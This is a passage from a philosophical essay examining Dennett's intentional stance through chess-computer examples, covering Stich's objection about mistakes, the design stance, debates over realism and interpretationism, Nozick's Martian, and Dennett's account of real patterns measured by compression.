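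If the computer wants to win and has noticed the checkmate, it won't play any of the seven moves that allow it, which leaves twelve. The predictor can reason that a player who is a knight behind would like to win one back. Six of the twelve moves advance a pawn and so give the king an escape square, and another brings the king next to e8, where it could capture the rook. After any of these, Black threatens to take the knight without being mated. White can move the knight away, so the threat doesn't win anything by force, but it gives the predictor good reason to expect one of these moves rather than the other five.

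The predictor still doesn't know which of the seven the computer will choose. A stronger player might narrow the list further by asking which pawn moves weaken Black's position. Dennett says a typical chess position offers many legal moves but only perhaps half a dozen with any merit. He considers the intentional stance successful when it narrows the choice this much, even if it can't single out one move.

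For a very simple program, the design stance gives a different and more exact prediction. Suppose the program uses Shannon's formula but examines only its own moves, not White's replies. Before it moves, White is a knight ahead and the score is about 3. Taking the knight lowers the score to about 0, which is good for Black, and no other move changes the material. The program will therefore take the knight and lose. If its designer makes it look one move further and check whether Black can answer White's reply, it will find the checkmate and avoid it. The intentional stance is reliable in this position only for programs that look at least that far ahead.

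Suppose a computer that usually plays well takes the knight anyway. A part may have failed, in which case the repairman should look at it. The owner may have set the computer to make mistakes so that beginners can beat it, and winning is then no longer its only goal. Or whoever entered the position may have left out the pawn on h7. In the position in the computer's memory, the king could then escape to h7, and taking the knight would be an excellent move.

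In the last case, the intentional stance works very well once the predictor knows about the missing pawn. She can say that the computer falsely believes h7 is empty, and predict from this that it will take the knight. The false belief even has the kind of history Dennett requires, since the rest of the stored position is correct. Dennett says we normally do the same with people who surprise us, first supposing that they hadn't heard something or wanted something else, and only later questioning their rationality. This leaves the case in which the computer has the right position and the right goal and still plays badly.

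### Stich's objection about mistakes

Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, a reprint of an essay from about thirty years earlier, argues that Dennett's method can't deal with ordinary mistakes. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives you two cents too little in change, your first thought is that he isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes quarters are worth 23 cents or wants to cheat you. But if an intentional system is by definition perfectly rational, it can't be bad at sums. Stich concludes that if we replaced our ordinary notions of belief and desire with Dennett's, we could no longer describe the boy's mistake, and psychologists who study bad reasoning would have to regard their own hypotheses as incoherent.

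Dennett had given Stich some grounds for this reading. In a passage that Stich quotes, Dennett wrote that the assumptions behind intentional explanation put the prediction of lapses "in principle beyond its scope". He qualified this in a footnote, acknowledging that we do sometimes predict, for example, that a chess opponent will forget about a knight once we move our queen. But he regarded such predictions as loose generalizations about human weaknesses, and thought that anyone who supported them rigorously would end up recasting them as predictions from the design or physical stance.

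In *Intentional Systems* Dennett had also considered building some error into the theory of belief. He compared this to adding a rule to chess that allows a certain number of illegal moves per game. If poor players made three unnoticed illegal moves in an average game, we would say they were playing ordinary chess badly, not a different game with a more tolerant rule. Similarly, Dennett thought, people who fail to draw a conclusion from their beliefs fall short of a standard without changing it.

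This is a good reply to anyone who wants to lower the standard, but it doesn't answer Stich's question about how to describe people who fall short of it. We can say that a player made an illegal move without changing the rules of chess, and we should be able to say just as easily that the boy believes he has given the right change. In a later passage, which Stich also quotes, Dennett accepts that people use a great deal of learned knowledge about how others think and what they want. He insists only that this knowledge is laid over a framework of rational belief and desire. Stich calls this the soft line and thinks it much better than the hard line, which allows only perfect rationality.

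Chess gives a further reason to prefer the soft line. The rules and the position logically determine whether White can force a win, so a player who believed everything that followed from her beliefs would know the answer to every chess problem. No human or computer can solve every chess problem. Even if a player could, assuming so wouldn't help anyone predict her moves, because the predictor would have to play perfectly too. Everyone who takes the intentional stance toward a chess computer must therefore assume that it works out some consequences of its beliefs and misses others.

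Stich's example helps show which consequences we expect someone to see. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to prevent an explosion. His data logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would recognize as a danger sign, but nobody could have derived it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months later. We wouldn't say that Oscar believed the equation at the time, and we wouldn't blame him. His colleague Otto has memorized an instruction to evacuate the building when a red light flashes. He sees the light and does nothing, and says it never occurred to him to give the order. We find this so hard to believe that we look for hidden motives. A strong chess program that missed a checkmate forty moves away would be in Oscar's position, but if it took the knight on d2, it would be in Otto's, and its owner would probably check the settings first to find out what was wrong.

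Dennett sometimes offered evolution as a reason to expect rationality. He suggested that if we found living things on another planet, we could assume that natural selection had given them generally appropriate responses to their surroundings. We could then work out what they needed and ascribe beliefs and desires to them. Stich replies that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which are not always true. An animal that once fell ill after eating a berry might do well to avoid everything that looked similar, even if most of it was harmless. Similarly, a developer who keeps whichever version of a chess program wins the most games may keep one that often scores positions wrongly, provided the errors don't lead it to choose worse moves.

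### Two mistakes that programs make

Many programs look ahead only to a limited depth, and this can lead to a mistake called the horizon effect. Suppose that a program is playing White and that its bishop is trapped. After any quiet move, Black will take the bishop, which costs White three points. White can also push a pawn and give check. Black then has to deal with the check and can't take the bishop yet, so the best reply is to capture the pawn, which costs White one point. If the program looks only at its own move and Black's reply, it compares the two results as follows:

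max(−3, −1) = −1

It therefore gives up the pawn. But the bishop is still trapped, and Black takes it on the next move. White has lost four points instead of three, because the check only pushed the loss of the bishop past the depth the program searched. Shannon's proposal to follow captures until the position settles may not help, because after Black takes the pawn it is White's turn, and White may have nothing to capture.

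It seems reasonable to say that there may be no fact of the matter about what the program believed when it gave up the pawn. We could say it believed the check would save the bishop, but on the next move it will again find that the bishop is lost, and it may give up a second pawn if it has another pawn check available. An observer who kept ascribing beliefs to it would have to say that it repeatedly discovered the danger and then forgot it. Dennett says there may also be no fact of the matter about what people believe in cases like self-deception, where the rules for interpreting them may not give a clear verdict.

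The mistake is still easy to predict once we know how far the program looks ahead. We can also still treat the program as rational in a limited way, since preferring to lose one point rather than three is sensible if it has only the results of a two-move search to go on. Dennett could say that it is acting rationally on the information it has. Stich could answer that the position and the rules already imply the loss of the bishop, so a perfectly rational agent with that information would know about it. Dennett's description works only if "information" means what the program has worked out, and to tell how much that is, we need to know something about its design or have seen many of its games.

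Fortresses produce a more stable kind of error. A fortress is a position that the weaker side can hold indefinitely despite having far fewer pieces. Suppose White has a king, a pawn on the h-file and a bishop that moves on light squares, while Black has only a king in the corner on h8. The pawn needs to reach h8 to become a queen, but h8 is a dark square, so the bishop can never attack it. If Black's king stays near the corner, White can't drive it out for good, and the game is a draw. But Shannon's formula counts three points for the bishop and one for the pawn, which puts White about four points ahead. Searching a few moves further doesn't help, because the material stays the same.

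Engines can now look up endings this small in tables of solved positions, but a program with only Shannon's formula would make the mistake every time. It is natural to say that such a program wrongly believes White is winning, and saying so also helps us predict what it will do. Playing White, it would give up a smaller but real advantage to reach this ending, and it would refuse a draw if it could. The error has the kind of history Dennett asks for, since it comes from a correct count of the pieces and a rule that usually works. Stich is right that we can describe mistakes in terms of beliefs. The fortress is an easier case than the horizon effect because the program keeps making the same mistake, so one false belief explains several of its moves.

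Stich proposes describing mistakes by comparing others with ourselves instead of with a perfect reasoner. On his theory, to say that someone believes something is roughly to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead us to assert it sincerely. This explains why the boy's arithmetic doesn't puzzle us, since we make such mistakes too, and why we find it hard to say what very irrational people believe. It works less well for chess computers, which choose moves quite differently from us. When an opponent predicts that the computer won't take the knight, she is thinking about what is good for Black, and it doesn't matter much whether the computer's reasoning resembles her own. Stich's account fits how we understand the boy, but Dennett's standard of rationality is more useful against an engine that plays well.

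### What counts as the design

When the assumption of rationality fails, Dennett advises going back to the design stance. Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, argue that he uses the term "design stance" for two methods. In what they call the teleological design stance, we assume that a thing has parts with functions that serve some purpose, and say nothing about who gave it that purpose. In the intentional designer stance, we also assume that a rational agent designed the thing with certain goals and beliefs. This second method includes taking the intentional stance toward the designer rather than the machine.

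Vermaas and colleagues find support for both readings in Dennett's work. Dennett says a designer's intentions don't settle what an artefact is for, since someone can use an old iron as a doorstop or a large computer as an anchor. But when he speaks of knowing how a chess computer is designed, they think he most naturally means knowing how its software developers intended it to work. He even calls Mother Nature the designer of living things. Vermaas and colleagues recommend keeping both methods, because people who study and make artefacts use both.

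A programming error shows how the two methods can lead to different predictions. Suppose a developer adds a number to the evaluation function to reward a safe king, but types a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the function rewards an exposed king instead. Someone who relies on her intentions will wrongly predict careful defence, while someone who studies what the number actually does will see that the program keeps exposing its king and will predict this correctly. The machine is following its instructions exactly, so the error isn't a breakdown.

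We might hesitate to say that the function of that number is to expose the king, since exposing the king doesn't help the program win. Dennett also allows us to drop talk of functions and simply follow the program's instructions, but then it is less clear what distinguishes the design stance from a very abstract physical description. The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker raised a related problem, which Vermaas and colleagues discuss. She argued that when we say an artefact is malfunctioning, we refer to what its designers or users intended. If the same is true of a heart or a kidney, the design stance depends on the intentional stance even for living things that nobody designed. If malfunction doesn't depend on anyone's intentions in either case, the design stance seems to collapse into the physical stance.

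The distinction also changes the order of the stances. Dennett seems to present the physical, design and intentional stances as a series in which each assumes more than the one before. According to Vermaas and colleagues, the teleological design stance fits this order, but the intentional designer stance assumes more than the intentional stance does, because it requires both that the thing has functions and that a rational agent gave it those functions. A person who refuses to ascribe beliefs to a chess computer, and explains its moves by what its developers wanted, still ascribes beliefs and desires to the developers, as someone who thinks the machine's intentionality is derived would expect.

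The developers' intentions are less informative with a trained engine such as Stockfish, because nobody wrote its scoring rule. An engineer who wants to know what some of the network's numbers do has to change them and see how the scores and moves change. She can learn what they contribute to the engine's play without assuming that anyone intended it.

### When the computer plays better than the predictor

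A predictor can also fail because the computer is better at finding the best move. Dennett mentioned this in 1971 as one of the limits of the intentional stance. Computers soon became better than most players, and they are now better than everyone. If someone could reliably predict Stockfish's moves by working out the best ones herself, she would play as well as Stockfish.

She can still predict a good deal. If the engine has a checkmate in one move, she can see it and be almost certain that the engine will play it. In a complicated position she may have no idea what it will do, but be just as certain that it will beat her. She reasons that it wants to win and is much better than she is at finding ways to do so, and she doesn't need to know what those ways are. Dennett makes a similar point about politicians and stock traders. We can't predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but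 we may be confident that he will side with the unions against his party.

If an engine has won its last thousand games against humans, we can expect it to win the next one without attributing beliefs or desires to it, just as we can expect a casino with a long record of profits to make one this year. The intentional stance is more useful when the situation changes. If the owner sets the engine to lose as quickly as possible, its record is a bad guide, but someone who takes the setting to have changed its goal will expect it to give away its pieces. She can also predict that an engine trying to win will punish an obvious blunder in a position it has never met before. But if two equally strong engines play each other, she can't predict the winner by treating both as very good players who want to win.

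An owner of the same engine could predict its move by running a second copy on another computer. If both copies searched in the same way and nothing went wrong, she would know the exact move without ascribing beliefs to the engine or understanding why the move was good. This is a prediction from the design stance, with a computer doing calculations that would be impractical by hand. It weakens Dennett's claim that only the intentional stance offers a manageable way to predict a strong chess computer, although an opponent who did this in a tournament would be cheating.

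We should also respond differently to a surprising move when the engine is very strong. When the boy at the lemonade stand gives the wrong change, we can check the sum and see that he was wrong. But if Stockfish gives up a rook for no apparent reason, a human opponent should assume she has missed something rather than call the move a blunder by the standard of her own play. Assuming that the engine is rational is useful here mainly because it gives her a reason to look again. She can predict what will follow if she finds the idea behind the move, but otherwise she has to wait and see.

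## Whether beliefs depend on someone interpreting the machine

An opponent may predict a chess computer's moves very well by ascribing beliefs to it, but that doesn't settle whether it has any. People also plan their mornings by saying that the sun will rise, though they know that the earth turns. Between 1971 and 1981, Dennett changed his mind about how much a successful prediction shows. On his earlier view, the computer's beliefs seem to be supplied by the opponent, but on his later view the computer has them and the opponent can discover them.

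### From a useful method to a claim about belief

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett held that a machine is an intentional system only relative to the methods someone is using to explain or predict what it does. He called the choice of method pragmatic, and neither right nor wrong in itself.

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett claimed that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if ascribing beliefs and desires to it lets us make a great many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He also said that a system has a particular belief if that belief belongs to the most predictive interpretation of the system. If the most predictive interpretation of a chess program includes the belief that its king is in danger, then the program believes this, and there is nothing more to its believing it.

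Instrumentalists about belief hold that talk of beliefs is a tool for making predictions, and that it can work well without describing anything real. Realists hold that beliefs exist, and that whether someone has a certain belief doesn't depend on whether it is useful to say so. Dennett compares belief, on the realist view, to a viral infection. A doctor can often guess from the outside that a patient has one, but the infection is a fact about the patient's body. Interpretationists hold that having a belief consists in being correctly interpretable as having it. Dennett used "interpretationism" for a looser view, on which asking what a person believes is like asking whether he has style, and the answer depends on what you are interested in. Byrne, in *Interpretivism*, uses that word for the stricter view to distinguish the two.

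The 1971 paper is closest to instrumentalism, although it never says that the computer has no beliefs. Byrne finds Dennett's claim in it obscure. In 1981 Dennett said that he was apparently both a realist and an interpretationist. He thought that belief is perfectly objective, but that we can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by seeing how well the stance works. A player can choose whether to adopt the stance, but once she has written down her predictions, it isn't up to her how many of them come true.

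The labels for Dennett's view continued to cause confusion. According to Stich, in *Connectionism, Realism, and realism*, Dennett called his view "instrumentalism", later described that as "a tactical error", and said he had always been a realist of some sort. Yet Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote a passage from Dennett's 1987 book that describes an emerging consensus that, strictly speaking, beliefs don't exist, though in practice we can't manage without talking about them.

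Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point, so nobody will find one by cutting an object open, but physicists have good reason to talk about them. He contrasted it with a point he had made up, the centre of the smallest sphere containing all the socks he had ever lost, which is just as exactly defined but useless. He thought that we are justified in talking about beliefs, as we are with centres of gravity, because it is useful to do so. One critic objected that centres of gravity are useful fictions, and another that they are perfectly real. Dennett left it to anyone who still found the labels illuminating to decide whether he was an instrumentalist or a realist.

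*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (Bennett, 1993) removes some of the confusion by separating the question of whether it is ever true that something believes its king is in danger from the question of whether there are such items as beliefs. The answers may differ. It can be true that a man walks with a limp without there being an object, the limp, that he carries around. Similarly, it could be true that a program believes its king is in danger even if no single item in its memory is that belief.

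The 1981 view improves on the pragmatic one, which, taken literally, gives the wrong result when two people know different amounts about the same machine. A club player can predict her opponent's program only by ascribing beliefs to it, while the program's owner can run a second copy and see the next move. Dennett came to think it intolerable that something could be a believer from one observer's point of view but not from a cleverer observer's. Ascribing beliefs to the program would work for either observer if they tried it.

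Someone could still doubt that predictions based on beliefs work as well as people think. Dennett considers an idea he associates with the American philosopher Richard Rorty, that our success in predicting one another comes partly from mutual encouragement. He replies that astrologers encourage one another too, but no one has ever got rich by betting on the patterns they see, only by selling them. Chess is well suited to the same test, because a predictor can seal her forecast in an envelope and later compare it with the record of the game.

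### Playing a machine of unknown origin

Suppose a woman plays chess online against an anonymous opponent and doesn't know that it is a program. After a few games she says that it wants to attack her king and hasn't noticed the threat on the other side of the board, and she predicts its moves well. Then she learns that an engineer wrote it to heat up a laptop so he could test the fan, and that he didn't care who won. Learning the program's purpose gives her no reason to change any of her predictions.

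The engineer assigned the program its purpose, and he could assign a meaning to its scores in the same way. The woman's ascriptions are more like those of the onlookers who expected a program to defend its king, since the program's play can prove them wrong. In 1971 Dennett considered it a merit of his method that we can treat a computer as an intentional system without considering its origin, what it is made of or whether it is conscious.

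This affects whether the machine's intentionality is derived. On the 1971 wording, a program is an intentional system only in relation to a predictor, so its intentionality seems to come from the predictor. On the 1981 wording, nobody has to be predicting it, and the woman's evidence includes nothing about the engineer. If the program has beliefs about her king in that sense, they don't depend on the engineer's intentions or on her opinion of the program. Searle would reply that the program has only as-if intentionality, and good predictions alone won't refute him.

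Dennett did not consistently hold that a system's beliefs are independent of its origins. In 1981 he described a method in which we work out what a system ought to believe given its place in the world and its purpose. In arguing that human intentionality is derived, he also came to argue that we can say what a machine wants only by using facts about what its owners want it for. Bennett disagrees. He thinks that what a creature believes depends on how it behaves, and would behave, in various surroundings. He points out that people explained one another by beliefs and desires for centuries before anyone had thought of evolution. The program in the fan test supports Bennett's view. Its owner wants it to produce heat, but someone who ascribed that goal to it could not use it to predict the program's chess moves.

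### The lectern

If being predictable is all it takes to be a believer, far too many things may count as believers. Dennett raised this problem using the example of the lectern in the room where he was lecturing. We could say that the lectern is fully rational, believes it is at the centre of the civilized world, and wants above all to remain there. Such an agent would stay put, as the lectern does. If this successful prediction makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

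Dennett answers that we learn nothing new by ascribing beliefs and desires to the lectern. We already knew that it would do nothing, and we chose the beliefs and desires to fit. If someone pushes it into a corner, an agent that wanted to be at the centre of the civilized world should try to get back, but the lectern doesn't. Someone defending the ascription can say that the lectern now believes the corner is the centre, but he will say so only after seeing that it hasn't moved.

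We can also ascribe mental states to a chess program that picks its moves at random. If it leaves its queen where a pawn can take it, we can say it was tired of the game, and if it captures a rook on the next move, we can say it had cheered up. We can always find such an explanation after a move, but it never helps us predict the next one. With a competent program, the player ascribes beliefs before the program moves and uses them to rule out most of the legal moves.

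This reply has a weakness because what people already know varies. Someone who had never seen furniture might learn a good deal from being told that the lectern wants to stay where it is. But the owner with a second copy of a chess engine already knows its next move, so ascribing beliefs to it tells her nothing new about that move. If Dennett's test were whether the ascription adds to a particular person's knowledge, the lectern would be a believer for the newcomer and the engine would not be one for its owner. Having beliefs would then be relative to the interpreter, which Dennett wanted to avoid.

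Bennett offers a stricter test that doesn't mention what anyone knows. He says we may explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only when this brings together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. He calls this the unity condition, and complains that Dennett often relies on something like it without ever making it part of his theory. An animal might wave its tentacles and draw them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. Since one kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, adding that the animal wants food explains nothing more. Another animal might get food in many different ways, in surroundings that don't look or smell alike. These surroundings have only one thing in common, which is that the animal can do something in each of them that will bring it food. We therefore need the idea of getting food to describe the pattern in its behaviour.

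Animals make mistakes, so Bennett loosens the description. The surroundings need only resemble, to the animal's senses, surroundings where it could get food. A frog-like creature that snaps at a bit of bark blowing past still fits the description.

The lectern fails the test, whoever is looking at it, because "heavy things stay where they are unless something moves them" accounts for everything it does. A chess program could fail too. Suppose a programmer has added an instruction never to capture a knight on d2 with a rook while White has a rook on e1. If that is the only reason the program doesn't take the knight, it resembles the animal with the tentacles, and we shouldn't say that it is afraid of being checkmated. But a program that searches ahead will decline to take knights, pawns and queens in positions with no arrangement of pieces in common. In all of them, the capture would lose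 more than it gained, or would appear to for a player who looked only as far ahead as the program does.

The program's own instructions could serve as one simple description of all these cases, since minimax takes up only a few lines. But minimax works by comparing the results of moves, so a person who uses it to explain the refusals is already describing them as the outcome of comparing what captures lead to. Bennett treats the justification as a matter of degree, with some things ranking too low to qualify at all. On his test a searching program clearly ranks above the lectern, but he doesn't say how high something must rank to have beliefs.

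### Whether the account is circular

The next difficulty is about the predictor, since only something with beliefs and desires of its own can take the intentional stance toward a machine. The objection then runs:

1. A thing has beliefs only if someone takes the intentional stance toward it.
2. Whoever takes the stance must already have beliefs.
3. So that person has beliefs only if someone takes the stance toward her, and so on without end.

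If this is Dennett's theory, it explains a program's beliefs in terms of a player's beliefs and never explains the player's. Lynne Rudder Baker (1988), in *Instrumental Intentionality*, made the broader charge that his official theory conflicts with how he treats its key concepts. The concept of a stance gives some reason to suspect such a conflict, since a stance is taken by a person with a purpose. Baker concluded that instrumentalism does not really avoid the choice between showing that beliefs are scientifically respectable and admitting that every ascription of them is false.

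The 1971 wording invites the objection because it mentions "someone who is trying to explain and predict". By 1981 Dennett could reject the first premise, holding that something is a believer because the strategy would succeed if anyone adopted it. Sugar in a sealed jar is soluble even if no one dissolves it. Likewise, a chess program playing itself overnight in a locked office is predictable even if no one is there to predict it. No actual interpreter is needed, so there is no endless series of interpreters.

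This stops the regress, but it may not remove the circle. Byrne states the view as follows:

x believes that p if and only if a suitably informed ideal interpreter would be disposed to ascribe to x the belief that p.

The ideal interpreter is an improved human being who never loses concentration and makes no mistakes about the physical facts. We can't stipulate that she knows what x believes, because that would make the statement trivial. Belief still appears on both sides of the statement, since to ascribe a belief to x is to believe something about x. Solubility is different, because we can say what it is for sugar to dissolve without mentioning solubility. Byrne concludes that the view presupposes facts about what an interpreter would think, and so can't explain what such facts consist in.

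He doesn't think this is fatal. He compares it to the claim that a state of affairs is morally good if and only if an impartial observer would judge it morally good. "Good" appears twice, but the claim is still substantial, because it implies that such an observer could discover every moral fact. In the same way, interpretationism implies that nobody has beliefs that an ideal interpreter would miss. But interpretationism doesn't explain how a merely physical thing can be about anything at all.

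Dennett could try to do without the interpreter, which is fairly easy in chess. We can write a procedure that lists the legal moves, removes those that lose something within a certain number of moves, and keeps the rest. Whether a program's actual moves stay within that list doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, or on whether a person, another machine, or no one carries out the procedure. In this narrow case, "predictable from the intentional stance" seems to have a non-circular definition.

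It would be much harder to do this for people. The rules for interpreting them refer to the beliefs and desires they ought to have, and no one has specified this "ought" without relying on the judgement of somebody who already understands people. Byrne also sees no sign that Dennett wants to eliminate the interpreter from his theory. If he did, the theory would become a claim that certain patterns of behaviour amount to belief, which needs its own defence. So predictability in principle is a good answer to the charge that nothing would have beliefs until someone else did. But it explains what belief is in a chess program only to the extent that we can define a good move without mentioning anyone's judgement.

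### Two accounts of a pawn left alone

Interpreters might also disagree. Suppose a program can take a pawn on b2 with its queen, far from its own king on g8, but doesn't. Brown says it wanted the pawn but believed its queen would be trapped there. Jones says it believed the pawn was safe to take but preferred to keep its queen near its king. Both accounts explain the move, but they ascribe contradictory beliefs.

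More games should help, because the two accounts lead to different predictions elsewhere. If a pawn is close to the program's king but taking it would trap the queen, Brown expects the program to decline it and Jones expects it to take it. If a pawn is far away and perfectly safe, they expect the opposite. Imagine that after a hundred such opportunities they have these results:

| Result | Number of positions |
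|---|---|
| Brown and Jones both right | 76 |
| Both wrong | 8 |
| Only Brown right | 8 |
| Only Jones right | 8 |

Each of them has been right 84 times. Suppose also that eight of the sixteen disagreements concerned nearby pawns that were traps and eight concerned distant pawns that were safe, and that the program took four pawns from each group. Then neither can do better by using the other's idea.

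The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that disagreements between equally successful interpretations were harmless. He accepted Quine's thesis that two schemes for translating a language could fit all the evidence equally well, with no fact to decide between them. In a passage that Dennett quotes, Davidson compares such schemes to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales. Air at 32 degrees Fahrenheit is at 0 degrees Celsius, and nobody concludes from this that temperature isn't real. In his view, one person's sentences can describe another's thoughts in more than one way, just as different sets of numbers can record the same weights.

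This is right about some cases. If Brown had said that the program expected to end up two pawns worse off, and Jones that it expected its chances of winning to fall by a certain percentage, they might need only a conversion table to reconcile their descriptions. But no table converts "the queen will be trapped" into "the queen will be safe". A difference in scale can't explain that disagreement, just as it can't explain why two thermometers give opposite results about which of two rooms is warmer.

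Dennett therefore calls the analogy flawed. In his example, Brown and Jones interpret a woman named Ella and have equally good records, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Dennett says, this need not show that Brown understood her better. Jones can attribute it to noise, the irregular behaviour his interpretation doesn't try to capture, as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. There may be two real patterns in what Ella does, in which case the observer can choose between them. The pragmatic choice of 1971 has a much smaller role here, because observers can choose between two equally successful interpretations but can't choose which interpretations succeed.

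The two observers disagree even about which of the program's moves were mistakes. When it takes a pawn near its king and loses its queen, Brown has to call this a lapse from its usual caution, while Jones thinks it typical. Dennett had earlier described two people who agree exactly about what a device will do but take it to be two different Turing machines (simple abstract computers). They disagree about which of its outputs are errors, and Dennett says the question of which machine it really is has no answer.

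Dennett doesn't think every interpretation is acceptable. If Jones has to invent a special motive each time the program goes after a distant pawn, his account has the same problem as the story about the lectern. In 1981 Dennett thought that radically different interpretations of a person could in theory be equally well supported, but that this possibility was negligible in practice. A chess program has a narrower range of behaviour than a person, so there is less evidence for choosing between interpretations of it.

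With a program, however, we can look inside. We might find that it never searches far enough to discover that a queen is trapped, and that its evaluation function subtracts a little for every square between the queen and the king. Most people would then say that Jones had explained the refusal on b2 correctly and Brown hadn't, although Brown's predictions were just as good. Dennett would say that we have moved to the design stance, where we should expect to find details that neither interpreter was trying to capture. He would be right that we changed stances, but that doesn't show that the details are irrelevant to what the program believed. Dennett concludes from the equal predictions that nothing deeper could settle the matter, but this conclusion also requires the claim that a system's beliefs depend only on the patterns in its behaviour. His case is more persuasive for a trained network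 in which engineers find nothing that corresponds to either account.

If nothing breaks the tie, it is unclear what to say about the program's belief, since Dennett's definition refers to the most predictive interpretation and here there are two. Byrne suggests that an ideal interpreter would call it indeterminate whether the program has the belief. The interpreter would have to say the same of an exact copy in the same position, and couldn't credit one with Brown's version and the other with Jones's. Curry (2020) goes further in *Interpretivism and norms*, arguing that people follow many different standards when they ascribe beliefs, and that interpretationists should accept that what someone believes can be indeterminate between interpreters. An opponent and a programmer might then disagree about a program without either being mistaken.

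The indeterminacy would still be limited. Brown and Jones agree that the program knew where the pawn was and that its queen could take it, and they would ascribe to it nearly all the same beliefs about the other pieces.

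## When the intentional stance stops being optional

Anyone who refuses to ascribe beliefs to a chess computer will probably lose to it, but people can put up with losing at chess. If that were the only penalty, the intentional stance would be optional in the way a map is optional for someone who doesn't mind getting lost. A philosopher who says that the stance is not optional could mean any of four things:

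1. There is no other practical way to predict what the thing will do.
2. Someone who drops the stance misses a pattern that is really there, however good her predictions are.
3. The thing has such rich connections with its surroundings that nobody can reinterpret its states at will.
4. Anyone who reasons and talks with others has to take the stance toward herself and toward them.

The lack of a practical alternative to the intentional stance is a fact about the predictor, and we may learn little from it about whether the machine has beliefs. Facts about the machine itself would include a pattern in its moves or a web of connections between it and the world.

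### When no other prediction is feasible

A person playing a chess computer can't trace its millions of calculations, so she has no practical alternative to the intentional stance. McCarthy (1979) thought that engineers would often be in the same position. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, he calls it legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when the belief expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Doing so is useful when it helps us understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or work out how to repair or improve it. He allows that even thermostats have beliefs. Ascribing beliefs is most straightforward for machines whose structure we know, but most useful when we know very little about how a thing works. An engineer with a thermostat's wiring diagram, for example, gains almost nothing by saying that it believes the room is cold.

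McCarthy considers a program whose complete listing we have. We could predict its behavior in any surroundings by simulating both together, without using the concept of belief. He still gives six reasons for ascribing beliefs to it. We may know the program but be unable to observe its present state. The simulation may be a billion times too slow, or we may not know enough about the surroundings to start it. No finite number of simulations will establish a general statement about how the program behaves. Beliefs and goals may be easier to understand than the listing. They are also likely to be closer to what the designer had in mind, which makes it easier to find faults. Finally, the difference between two programs may be easiest to state as a difference in what they believe.

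The program took the knight on d2 because someone had left out the pawn on h7. Its owner can find the fault by asking what false belief would make the capture sensible, and then checking a single number in the machine's memory.

McCarthy says that all six reasons come from limits on our ability to acquire and use knowledge. He suspects that this is why we describe anything at a higher level. Programmers ignore the circuits, and circuit designers ignore the chemistry of transistors. But he notes that a programmer never has to look at the circuits, because the values of a program's variables completely determine its result, whereas a description of people's beliefs and goals is always incomplete. We can't fully predict what people will do from such a description, even if the underlying physical processes are deterministic.

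If our limits were the whole story, someone without those limits could dispense with beliefs altogether.

### The Martian physicist

Robert Nozick raised this problem with Dennett. Suppose Martians arrive and understand us as well as engineers understand thermostats. They can predict everything we do from physics alone, including the ink marks that will record the closing Dow Jones average several days from now. They never treat us as having beliefs. If being a believer only meant that observers had no better way to predict us than by attributing beliefs to us, we would be believers for one another but not for the Martians.

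Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something perfectly objective. They can watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors and predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone and how his vocal cords will vibrate. But they don't see that countless other movements, by him or by somebody else, would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett compares them to someone who has examined an engine's spark plugs but doesn't understand the engine, because he doesn't realize that a variety of devices would do the same job in those sockets.

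The Martians could also calculate what the market would do for each different set of finger movements, and they would keep getting the same answer. But they couldn't state the generalization that covers these results, because they have no way to say that each set of movements is an order for 500 shares. The same would be true if they watched a chess computer. One opponent clicks on a square and another types "Re8", and the machine gives the same reply to both. A Martian following the electric currents would see two very different events and would have to discover that both were the same rook move.

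Dennett also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. They listen as Mrs Gardner learns by telephone that her husband will be home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among much else, how the car will brake at a junction five miles away to avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how she could know that the person who got out to visit the shop would get back in.

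A member of an Oxford audience objected that the Martian could include the human in his calculations, and then her prediction wouldn't surprise him. Dennett agreed that the Martian could foresee every word of it. But he thought the Martian would still be baffled that a piece of machinery with so little information about cars and roads could produce a true sentence about what this car would do.

### Measuring a pattern

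Ten years later Dennett explained more exactly what it means for a pattern to be real. He made six pictures, each with 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. A program printed ten black dots, then ten white, and so on along each row, which gives five black squares, a pattern he calls "bar code". The program also changed some of the dots at random: 1% in one picture, 10% in another, 25% in two more, 33% in the fifth and 50% in the last. The squares are obvious at 1%, but at 50% nobody can tell the picture from random dots.

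Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one to specify whether each dot is black or white. Dennett calls this list the bit map. It works for any picture, even one with no pattern. But the clearest picture has a much shorter description, such as "bar code, except for dots 57, 88, ...". Dennett adapts the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness to say that a pattern is real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, whether or not anyone can think of that description.

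How much we save depends on how we record the exceptions. Picking out one dot from 900 takes about 9.8 bits, so the nine exceptions at 1% noise take 88. At 10% noise, naming all 90 exceptions takes 883 bits, which hardly improves on the bit map. A better code takes advantage of how rare exceptions are. If each dot has a probability p of being an exception, the best possible code uses on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

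bits per dot. At 1% noise, an exception costs 6.64 bits and an ordinary dot costs only 0.0145. Nine exceptions and 891 ordinary dots therefore cost 59.8 + 12.9, or about 73 bits. Dennett doesn't calculate these costs, but the same formula gives them for all his pictures:

| Noise | Expected exceptions | Bits if we name each position | Bits with the best code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 88 | 73 |
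| 10% | 90 | 883 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,208 | 730 |
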